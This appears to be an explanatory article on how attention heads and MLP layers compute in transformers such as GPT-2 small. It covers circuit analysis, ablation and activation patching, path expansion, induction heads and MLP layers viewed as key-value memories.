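# Attention heads and MLP layers in explanations of language models

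## What do attention heads and MLP layers do in a language model?

Attention heads and MLP layers do most of the computing in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. An attention head copies information from earlier words of a text to the current one. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) transforms the information already at a single word. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that explains a model's behaviour by how its internal parts work, has to account for both, but much of its early work explained behaviour by attention heads alone, leaving out whatever MLP layers contribute.

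To see what attention heads and MLP layers do, we can follow one sentence through GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers often study it because it is tiny by current standards. The sentence, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary".

### From tokens to a prediction

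GPT-2 small first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. For each token, it looks up a vector of 768 numbers called the token embedding (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output.

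Twelve transformer blocks follow. Each contains an attention layer with 12 heads and then an MLP layer. If $h$ is the residual stream as it enters a block, then

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

These formulas omit layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer processes it. Each component can only add to the stream, though it can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus everything that the 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this decomposition as central to this kind of analysis because it lets researchers ask what any one component contributed.

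After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position (here the word "to") into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

So the prediction comes from the vector at "to", which at the start contains no information about Mary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, considered a model with no blocks. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can learn little more than which tokens often follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding any number of MLP layers would not remove this limit, because they process each position separately. Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information between positions.

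### What a head computes

For each position $i$, a head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

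A head's attention weights for one position sum to 1. In GPT-2 small, the queries, keys and values each have $d_{\text{head}} = 64$ entries, so each head reads from and writes to a small subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream.

Wang and colleagues found heads in the last few layers that, at the word "to", place an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name and copy it towards the output. If the correct name is "Mary", such a head adds to the vector at "to" roughly 0.59 times a transformed copy of the vector at "Mary", plus smaller shares from the other positions. Elhage and colleagues analyse the weighting and the copying separately, calling the first the "query-key circuit" and the second the "output-value circuit". The softmax makes the weighting non-linear, but once the weights are fixed, the rest is matrix multiplication, so the head's output is a linear function of the vectors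 it copies.

### What an MLP layer computes

The MLP layer takes the vector at one position, expands it into a longer vector, applies a non-linear function $f$ to each entry, and projects the result back:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}} = \sum_{m} f(w^{\text{in}}_m \cdot x + b_m)\, w^{\text{out}}_m + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The right-hand side splits the layer into neurons, of which GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer. Each neuron has an input vector $w^{\text{in}}_m$, which determines when it fires, and an output vector $w^{\text{out}}_m$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret each pair of vectors as an entry in a memory.

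Without the function $f$, the layer would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Suppose the neuron's input is 1 for "Nobel" plus 1 for "Peace" minus a bias of 1.5, and $f$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. With both words present, the neuron outputs 0.5. With only one, its input is −0.5 and it outputs zero. A linear function can't detect the pair in this way, because if it is zero when neither word is present and zero for each word alone, it is also zero for both together. To raise the score for "Prize" after "Nobel Peace", it would also have to raise it for at least one of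 the words alone, for example after "War and Peace". GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, for the same purpose, and this makes the MLP layer the main non-linear step within a position.

Many current models use a gated version instead. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, give the form found in Llama, Meta's family of open models:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_D\big(\phi(W_G\,x) \odot W_U\,x\big),$$

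where $\phi$ is again a non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two input vectors. One feeds the gate $\phi$, the other supplies a number that the gate multiplies. Since that number can be negative, the same neuron can push its output vector in either direction, which a ReLU neuron cannot do.

### Where the parameters sit

If the residual stream has width $d$, the query, key, value and output matrices of all the heads in one layer together hold $4d^2$ parameters. The standard MLP layer is usually four times as wide as the stream, so its two matrices hold $8d^2$. The MLP layer therefore has two thirds of each block's parameters, as Geva and colleagues pointed out. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, each block has 2,359,296 parameters in attention and 4,718,592 in the MLP layer, ignoring bias terms. The twelve blocks total 84,934,656, which matches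 the model configuration in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026). The embedding table adds 38.6 million, so the MLP layers make up a little under half of the entire model.

The MLP layers' share of a block's parameters varies with the architecture. A gated MLP layer has three matrices, and at the width that Dong and colleagues use ($4d$) it would take up three quarters of a block. Some newer models also let several heads share keys and values, which reduces attention's share further. The MLP share is largest in mixture-of-experts models, which hold many alternative MLP layers side by side and run only a few of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 114.71 billion MLP parameters and 0.96 billion attention parameters for the larger model, but only 5.13 billion of the model's parameters are active for any one token. Subtracting attention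 and the unembedding leaves about 3.6 billion active parameters in the MLP layers, or roughly four fifths of the blocks' active parameters. These figures don't measure importance, but it would be odd to explain a model without mentioning the layers that hold most of its weights.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

In principle, individual neurons are natural units for explaining an MLP layer, because $f$ acts on each neuron separately. Single coordinates of the residual stream are not meaningful in the same way, because rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

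A single neuron often fires strongly on unrelated inputs. For example, a neuron might respond to both cooking instructions and the names of rivers. Changing its activation would then affect the model's behaviour on both, and the label "the river neuron" would describe only part of its activity. Barez and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to describe what the fragments had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, which is encouraging, but they found 3.6 per neuron on average. Looking only at the top 25 fragments also makes neurons seem easier to describe than they are. In the same model, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer, so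 an average neuron must also fire, more weakly, on many inputs that the students didn't see.

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable property of the input or output. If a layer represents three features with two neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

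Not everyone accepts that neurons are such poor units, as the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to re-express a model's activations in a larger set of units, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each unit will mean one thing. So it would be too strong to call neurons unreadable. But heads are easier to start with, because each has an attention pattern that one can look at, and a layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and 3,072 neurons.

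### How researchers test causal claims

A component's attention pattern, or a list of texts that activate it, suggests what the component does. To test this, researchers change the component's output and measure the effect on the model's prediction.

The usual measure is the logit difference, in this example the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this type, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, although the average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent. The probability depends on both whether a name comes next and which name it is, and the logit difference isolates the second. The logit difference also suits the residual stream, where the outputs of components are added together. According to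 Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer.

However, the measure is zero for a component that raises both names' scores equally, even if the model would never have produced a name without that component. The measure can also mislead when an intervention damages the model in general, because lowering the wrong name's score counts as an improvement.

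Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative, and the measured effect depends on the replacement. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 and one component contributes 2 of it directly. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which lowers the difference to 1.5. Mean ablation uses the average output over a set of comparable sentences. If that average contributes 0.5, the difference falls to 2. Swap ablation (often called "resample ablation") uses the output from another sentence, for instance one where "John" is the right answer. If the component contributes −2 there, the difference falls to −0.5, so the wrong name now has the higher logit. The component's measured effect is therefore 2, 1.5 or 4 depending on the method, and no single one of these is its true effect.

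Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs where but keeps the sentence's grammar intact, so their tests could not pick out a component whose function is to supply that grammar.

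Activation patching generalises the swap. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the outputs of, for example, every MLP layer.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the output of one MLP layer with the saved one.
3. Record how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat for the next layer.

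Copying from an altered prompt into the original shows which components the behaviour needs, while the reverse shows which are enough to restore it. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" model, replacing the output of either the head or the neuron with one from a random prompt breaks the completion, but only the neuron restores it in the other direction, because the head's output is useless while "Peace" is still missing. Either way, patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", for example, will not find whatever makes the model predict a country.

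Researchers combine such results into a circuit, a subset of the model's components and their connections that they propose as the explanation of one behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside it. For the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87 per cent.

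A faithful circuit can still be a bad description. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which does the job. Say that each alone produces a logit difference of 4. A researcher who finds only one of them will report perfect faithfulness. Completeness, the requirement that a circuit contain every component that the model uses for the behaviour, exposes the gap: knock out the known circuit, and the researcher's account predicts 0 while the model still scores 4. When Wang and colleagues tested their own circuit this way, removing heads at random or one class at a time produced only small gaps. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. (Barez and colleagues use "completeness" differently, for the amount of behaviour that the identified components account for, which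 is closer to faithfulness as defined here.)

### Two meanings of "attention-only"

Papers use "attention-only" for two different things. One is a model with no MLP layers, such as the transformers of at most two layers that Elhage and colleagues built. The heads in such a model do everything beyond predicting from the current token, so an explanation in terms of heads leaves out no other kind of layer. It is unclear how far the findings apply to ordinary models, and Elhage and colleagues called the omission of MLP layers "a major weakness" of their work.

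GPT-2 small, by contrast, has 12 MLP layers, and the explanation by Wang and colleagues names none of them, which makes it a head-only circuit. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers in the experiments behind it, so the 87 per cent is the performance of 26 heads plus every MLP layer, each still computing on whatever input it received. To trace which heads affect which, they used a finer form of patching that counts a path from one head to another as direct if it passes through no third head, even if it passes through several MLP layers.

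The "Nobel Peace Prize" model shows how much a head-only circuit can differ from an attention-only model. The head-only circuit would consist of one head. It would get a perfect score on a faithfulness test as long as the neuron kept running in the background, but it would not explain where "Prize" comes from. Deleting the MLP layer to get an attention-only model would remove this mechanism for completing the phrase.

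## Why did the first circuit studies leave the MLP layers out?

The first circuit studies left out MLP layers mostly for practical reasons. In a transformer without them, researchers can multiply the weight matrices together and read off how each earlier token affects the prediction. With MLP layers, they first have to work out what thousands of neurons respond to, which almost nobody could do in 2021. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore began with models that had zero, one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. Their algebra shows exactly where an MLP layer obstructs this analysis.

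### Splitting a head into two circuits

A head has four matrices, but they always act in pairs. The score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ depends only on the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and what the head then writes depends only on $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

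The first product is the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit. ("Circuit" here means a product of matrices inside one head, which is narrower than the usual sense of a set of components that explains a behaviour.)

An attention head is linear once its attention weights are fixed. The same is true of a whole attention-only model, apart from layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues set aside. If we record every attention weight $A_{ij}$ in one run and hold them fixed in a second, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The query-key circuits separately explain the attention weights themselves.

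### Multiplying out a one-layer model

A linear function of a sum is the sum of the function's values on each part. Path expansion uses this to rewrite the model as a sum of end-to-end paths from an input token to the logits. Let $t_j$ be a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, $W_E$ the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. For a model with one attention layer,

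$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\; t_j.$$

The first term is the direct path, which passes through no head. A zero-layer model has only this path, and training pushes it towards a table of bigram statistics, the probabilities of each token given the one before. Larger models also have the direct path, but there it only has to supply the bigram statistics that the other paths don't.

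Each head adds its own path. The matrix $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. A second matrix of the same size, $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E$, shows how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one. Both can be computed from the weights without running the model on any text.

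Together the tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. Each consists of an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token, with a gap allowed between the first two. For instance, a head can raise the score of "mind" after "keep … in". Some skip-trigrams are obscure without background knowledge, such as one that raises the score of "nes" when "K" follows an earlier "Israel", because the Israeli parliament is the Knesset. Most of the heads' capacity goes into copying, which raises the score of an earlier token in places where it could plausibly come next.

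The tables also predict mistakes. A head's attention weight depends on the earlier token and the current one, while its effect on the logits depends on the earlier token and the next one. No part of the head depends on all three. If a single head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models. An MLP layer could prevent them, because once a head has copied "keep" to the position of "in", a neuron can respond to the two tokens together, as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example does. A model without neurons can give each phrase its own head, but it will usually run out of heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* suggests that the model may then spread skip-trigrams that share an earlier token over several heads, so that no head's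 tables can be read on their own.

Even a readable table has 2.5 billion entries when the vocabulary is about 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a large database whose workings are fully understood but whose contents nobody could hold in their head. The skip-trigram description is also slightly less exact than the algebra behind it, because the softmax makes each attention weight depend on every other token the head can attend to.

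### Two layers and the induction head

In a model with two layers, a second-layer head can use the output of a first-layer head when it computes its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. V-composition chains two copying steps, so that information moves from one position to a second and then to a third. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, which mattered much more. When Elhage and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed and cut all paths through two heads in succession, the model's predictions got only slightly worse.

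The main use the two-layer models made of K-composition was the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Take the text "Doctor Smith called. Doctor", and treat each word and the full stop as one token. The model should predict "Smith", as follows:

1. In layer one, a previous-token head at "Smith" attends to the token just before it and writes, in effect, "the token before me was *Doctor*" into the residual stream at "Smith".
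2. In layer two, the induction head computes a query from the second "Doctor", the current position.
3. It compares this query with the keys. The key at "Smith" now contains information about the preceding "Doctor", so the two match, and the head attends to "Smith".
4. The head's output-value circuit copies "Smith", which raises its logit.

In the third step, the head finds "Smith" by the token in front of it, and would find any other name in that place just as well. The algebra shows how. If $W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}$ is the output-value circuit of the previous-token head, and that head attends entirely to the previous token, then the stream at position $j$ contains $x_j + W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} x_{j-1}$, and the score (before scaling) includes

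$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \;+\; x_i^\top W_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, x_{j-1}.$$

The second term compares the current token with the one before position $j$. If it gives "Smith" a score of 6 and the other four positions score zero, "Smith" receives a weight of $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or 0.99. If we ablate the previous-token head, the match disappears, all five scores are zero and each position gets a weight of 0.2. The induction head's attention pattern alone shows that it attends to "Smith", but not that this depends on the previous-token head.

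Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on sequences of random tokens, repeated several times. Ordinary word statistics are useless for predicting such sequences, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that this "looks a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm" than the memorisation found in one-layer models.

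Even so, the first account of this small model was incomplete. A bug in the team's software had hidden some of the composition between heads, and the corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Path expansion also gets unwieldy with depth. A path can go through any one of the 12 heads in a layer or skip the layer, so a two-layer model has 13 × 13 = 169 paths. GPT-2 small without its MLP layers would have $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, which is too many for anyone to read, although the algebra would still be exact.

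### Where an MLP layer breaks the sum

An MLP layer causes a different problem, even in the smallest model. A neuron with a threshold of 1.5, like the one in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, could instead receive an input of 1.0 from each of two heads. It would then output 0.5 when both heads write and nothing when only one does.

Path expansion can't divide the 0.5 between the two heads, because it requires $f(a+b)$ to equal $f(a)+f(b)$, which is false for this neuron. Removing either head lowers the output by 0.5, so by that measure they contribute 1.0 in total, twice the actual output. If we instead add the heads one at a time, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.5, whichever order we choose. Averaging the two orders gives each head 0.25, which adds up to the right total, but this is only a bookkeeping convention, because removing one head never changes the output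 by 0.25.

Freezing the neuron, as we froze the attention weights, gives each head a clear share of the output again, but it doesn't explain why the neuron is on. With the neuron fixed in its "on" state, the output is 1.0 + 1.0 − 1.5. If one head is missing, this formula gives −0.5, while the real neuron gives zero. For attention weights, the query-key circuit explains the weights in terms of pairs of positions. Explaining why a neuron is on involves everything that has written to the stream at that position, and there are thousands of neurons per layer.

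The algebra does survive on either side of the neuron. In a one-layer model with an MLP layer, Elhage and colleagues write the inputs to the neurons as

$$a_i = W_{\text{in}} W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_{\text{in}} W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j,$$

which is the earlier formula with the neurons' input weights in place of the unembedding. It gives the amount by which each token, attended to by each head, excites or inhibits a given neuron. On the output side, the effect of a neuron in the last MLP layer on the logits is again a plain linear function. So the paths run up to the neuron and start afresh after it, and to join the two halves one has to know what the neuron's activation stands for.

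MLP layers are hard to include in a circuit because a neuron usually doesn't stand for one recognisable thing. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature is typically spread over a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so a circuit that traces it precisely becomes too large to handle.

### What the researchers thought of the omission

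Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving MLP layers out. First, attention heads posed problems that earlier work on image networks had not faced, and studying them in isolation made the mathematics cleaner. Second, the researchers had "simply had much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". They planned to address this "major weakness" in later work.

Early circuit researchers had reasons to expect interpretable MLP neurons, since the activation function acts on each neuron separately and a layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. But they found few good hypotheses about what the neurons respond to, except for neurons about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

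"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" predicted that researchers could probably understand only a small portion of a large model by studying attention alone. Attention has one third of the parameters, but the portion would be smaller than that because many heads interact with MLP layers. In a February 2023 update, Chris Olah, one of the authors, still listed the lack of progress on MLP layers as the paper's biggest weakness.

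An early attempt at a solution was to change the model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, compare a network's parameters to the code of a compiled program and its activations to the variables. A line of code makes sense only if one knows what its variables stand for. Path expansion had avoided the question by rewriting the model without intermediate variables, and the non-linearity of MLP layers rules that out. They therefore tried to train models whose neurons would be easier to read, by replacing the usual activation function with

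$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

With the new activation function, the neurons in a layer compete with each other. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size, so the function penalises features spread over many neurons. On its own, it made models perform like ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller, but adding a layer normalisation step after it restored performance.

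Readers who did not know which type of model a neuron came from could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60 per cent of neurons, up from 35 per cent, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. The readable neurons also gave a first idea of what MLP layers do at different depths. Neurons in early layers often respond to words that the tokeniser has split into pieces and those in middle layers to more abstract properties, while those in late layers help to turn concepts back into tokens.

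However, the normalisation step probably undoes part of the benefit. It rescales the whole vector, so a pattern that the activation function has shrunk can grow back to a useful size. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suspected that the model kept some spread-out features in these small activations, where they are even harder to find. If so, the readable 60 per cent is a poor measure of how much of the layer's computation researchers had understood. The method also requires training a new model, so researchers can't use it to explain the neurons of an existing one.

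### The case for starting with attention

Given these difficulties, starting with heads was sensible. Researchers can analyse a head's weights exactly in small models, and they can use its attention pattern to form a hypothesis to test. Most importantly, heads do some recognisable jobs in ordinary models as well, as in Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. The MLP layers don't stop one head from reading what another has written, because both heads use the same residual stream.

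Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the most ambitious claim for attention in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this ability by how much lower the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token) is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In the 34 models they studied, this difference grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking a geometric average.

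Induction heads formed in the same short window. One-layer models, which can't form them, never developed much in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which let one head do what normally takes two. With this change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models too, and earlier in deeper ones. This is good evidence that an induction mechanism is enough to produce the jump, but it doesn't show whether large models rely on it for most of their in-context learning after training.

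Olsson and colleagues were unusually explicit about how far their evidence reached. They graded it for two claims and three groups of models, where "small" means one to six layers:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
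| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grade for the second claim is lower for small models with MLP layers than for those without, even though the experiment is the same. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from both groups, and in-context learning fell. Without MLP layers, in-context learning has to be essentially a sum of contributions from heads, so the drop measures what the heads contribute. With MLP layers, the drop could also come from interactions between heads and neurons. If an induction head helps to activate a neuron, removing the head also stops the neuron from activating, and the whole loss is attributed to the head. Olsson and colleagues therefore called their ablations only "suggestive" for models with MLP layers, and they had no ablations for the large models.

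For large models, they did have striking examples. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, one head that passes their test for induction heads on random tokens also attends to the matching word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another helps sort pairs of words such as "purple snake" and "March fish" into four categories, placing about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right category.

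But it is unclear how much of this ability comes from the heads. A head that matches "temple" in English with its German equivalent needs vectors that represent the two words similarly. Olsson and colleagues suggest that earlier layers, some of which are MLP layers, may supply such vectors. They also found that the translation head doesn't always raise the score of the correct word directly, and guessed that later layers process its output further. The head may well do the matching and moving, while MLP layers prepare its input and process its output.

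Later studies of small models have mostly strengthened the case. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* studies transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the previous one, with probabilities that differ between sequences. During training, the models first predict all tokens equally, then use how often each token appears in the context, and then switch quickly to the correct rule, using heads that estimate how often each token has followed the current one. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models from scratch on a symbolic version of the Mary and John task. A model with two layers of one head each did about as well as one with several heads. These results establish that attention can carry out such computations by itself, but they can't establish that a language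 model with MLP layers carries them out in the same way.

The docstring circuit, from 2023, is a useful check on the whole strategy because it concerns a more complicated behaviour in a model with no MLP layers, so any gaps in the explanation can't be due to them. Two researchers studied a four-layer attention-only model trained on text and Python code. A docstring is a description of a function, written inside the code, that often lists the function's arguments in order. If the arguments are "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has already described "load" and "size", the next name should be "files".

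The circuit combines two searches. At the position where the next name should appear, an induction head retrieves the last name described, "size". Other heads have carried information about "size" along the function's definition, past the comma, to the position of "files". Two heads in the final layer match the two pieces of information, attend to "files" and copy it. The researchers confirmed the main steps by patching each head's output at each position.

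They had also made the task harder by adding extra names to the definition, so that the model could not succeed by counting lines or ruling out names already used. Here the model chose the right name 56 per cent of the time, and the circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. One head acted as both an induction head in the docstring and a previous-token head in the definition, and a follow-up study found that it has several other roles. So leaving out MLP layers made the algebra exact but did not guarantee a complete explanation.

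## How can an MLP layer store an association and read it back?

An MLP layer can store an association, say between a country and its currency, in one neuron's input and output vectors. The input vector matches the country's representation in the residual stream, and the output vector raises the currency's score. Geva and colleagues therefore call the input vector a key and the output vector a value. They treat the whole layer as a memory whose output is the sum of its values, each weighted by how well its key matches the layer's input.

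Attention heads have keys and values too, but a head computes them from the current text, so it can only retrieve what the text contains. An MLP layer's keys and values are weights fixed by training, so the layer can supply "yen" after a text that mentions only Japan. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so one strong match weakens the others, but neuron activations in an MLP layer have no fixed total, so hundreds of neurons or none can fire at once.

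### A lookup with four countries

Suppose the residual stream has four dimensions and the layer has one ReLU neuron per country, with no bias:

| Country | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | (1, 0, 0, 0) | euro |
| Japan | (0, 1, 0, 0) | yen |
| Switzerland | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | franc |
| Liechtenstein | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | franc |

If each country's representation equals its key, and the three currency vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then a currency's score is the sum of the activations of the neurons that write it.

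With only the first two neurons, the input for Austria has a dot product of 1 with Austria's key and 0 with Japan's, so "euro" scores 1 and "yen" scores 0. Switzerland's key overlaps with Austria's, so if we add a neuron for Switzerland, the input for Austria activates it at 0.6. "Franc" then scores 0.6, still below "euro". Adding a neuron for Liechtenstein contributes another 0.6, which raises "franc" to 1.2. The layer now gives the wrong currency for Austria, even though Austria's own neuron hasn't changed and is still the most active.

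Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, split the margin of the right answer over a wrong one into a signal and cross-talk from the other stored pairs:

$$\text{margin} = \underbrace{(v_i - u)\cdot v_i\; K(k_i, k_i)}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} (v_i - u)\cdot v_t\; K(k_t, k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value for Austria, $u$ is the vector for "franc", and $K$ measures how well two keys match. In this example, $K$ is the dot product of the two keys. The signal is 1, the cross-talk is −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2, and the margin is −0.2.

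One remedy is a threshold. With a bias of −0.6, Austria's neuron outputs 0.4 for Austria and the other three output zero, so all four lookups are right again. But the layer now tolerates less noise. If an attention head delivers the vector for Austria at half strength, no neuron fires.

The other remedy is to choose better keys, since a key doesn't have to equal the representation it should match. The key (1, 0, −0.75, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with Austria and 0 with the other three countries. Such keys exist for every country only if the countries' vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more countries than dimensions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, so a purely linear lookup over its vocabulary can't avoid interference.

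If keys don't overlap, the non-linear function isn't needed, because the single matrix $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ returns $v_j$ for the input $k_j$. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a simplified transformer, designed by Bietti and colleagues, in which such a matrix replaces the MLP layer and stores how likely each token is to follow each other token. A head's output-value circuit is also a matrix and can store pairs in the same way, so the ability to store associations doesn't by itself distinguish MLP layers from attention. The non-linear function in an MLP layer adds a way to suppress partial matches.

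### What the first studies found

Geva and colleagues tested the key-value reading on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. Annotators examined the 25 text fragments that most activated each neuron they labelled, and counted a pattern only if at least three fragments shared it. They classified a pattern as shallow if the fragments shared wording and as semantic if they shared a topic. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the fragments fitted at least one pattern.

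Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common from layer 10. In the first layer, for example, one neuron fired on fragments ending in "substitutes". A neuron in layer 13 fired on fragments that stop partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 fired on fragments about television shows that shared no wording. Deleting the last word of a fragment also changed a neuron's activation less in the upper layers, which supports the same trend without relying on annotators. The trend also fits what Elhage, Hume and colleagues later saw in their softmax linear unit models.

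The evidence about values was weaker. Multiplying a value by the unembedding matrix scores every word in the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues compared the top-scoring word with the word that actually came next in the fragment that activated the neuron most. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, and agreement rose to 3.5 per cent in the upper layers. Random guessing would give 0.0004 per cent, but that is a very low baseline because some words are far more common than others. "The" makes up a few per cent of English text, so a value that scored it highest would agree thousands of times more often than random guessing. A better baseline would pair each value with the fragment of a different neuron.

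Individual cases are more convincing. One neuron in layer 15 fires on phrases like "owing in large", and its value ranks "part" highest. "Part" was the next word in 92 per cent of the 50 fragments that activated the neuron most. However, Geva and colleagues found this neuron among the 100 whose values had the most confident top word, and only 46 of those had any fragment in their top 50 that was followed by that word.

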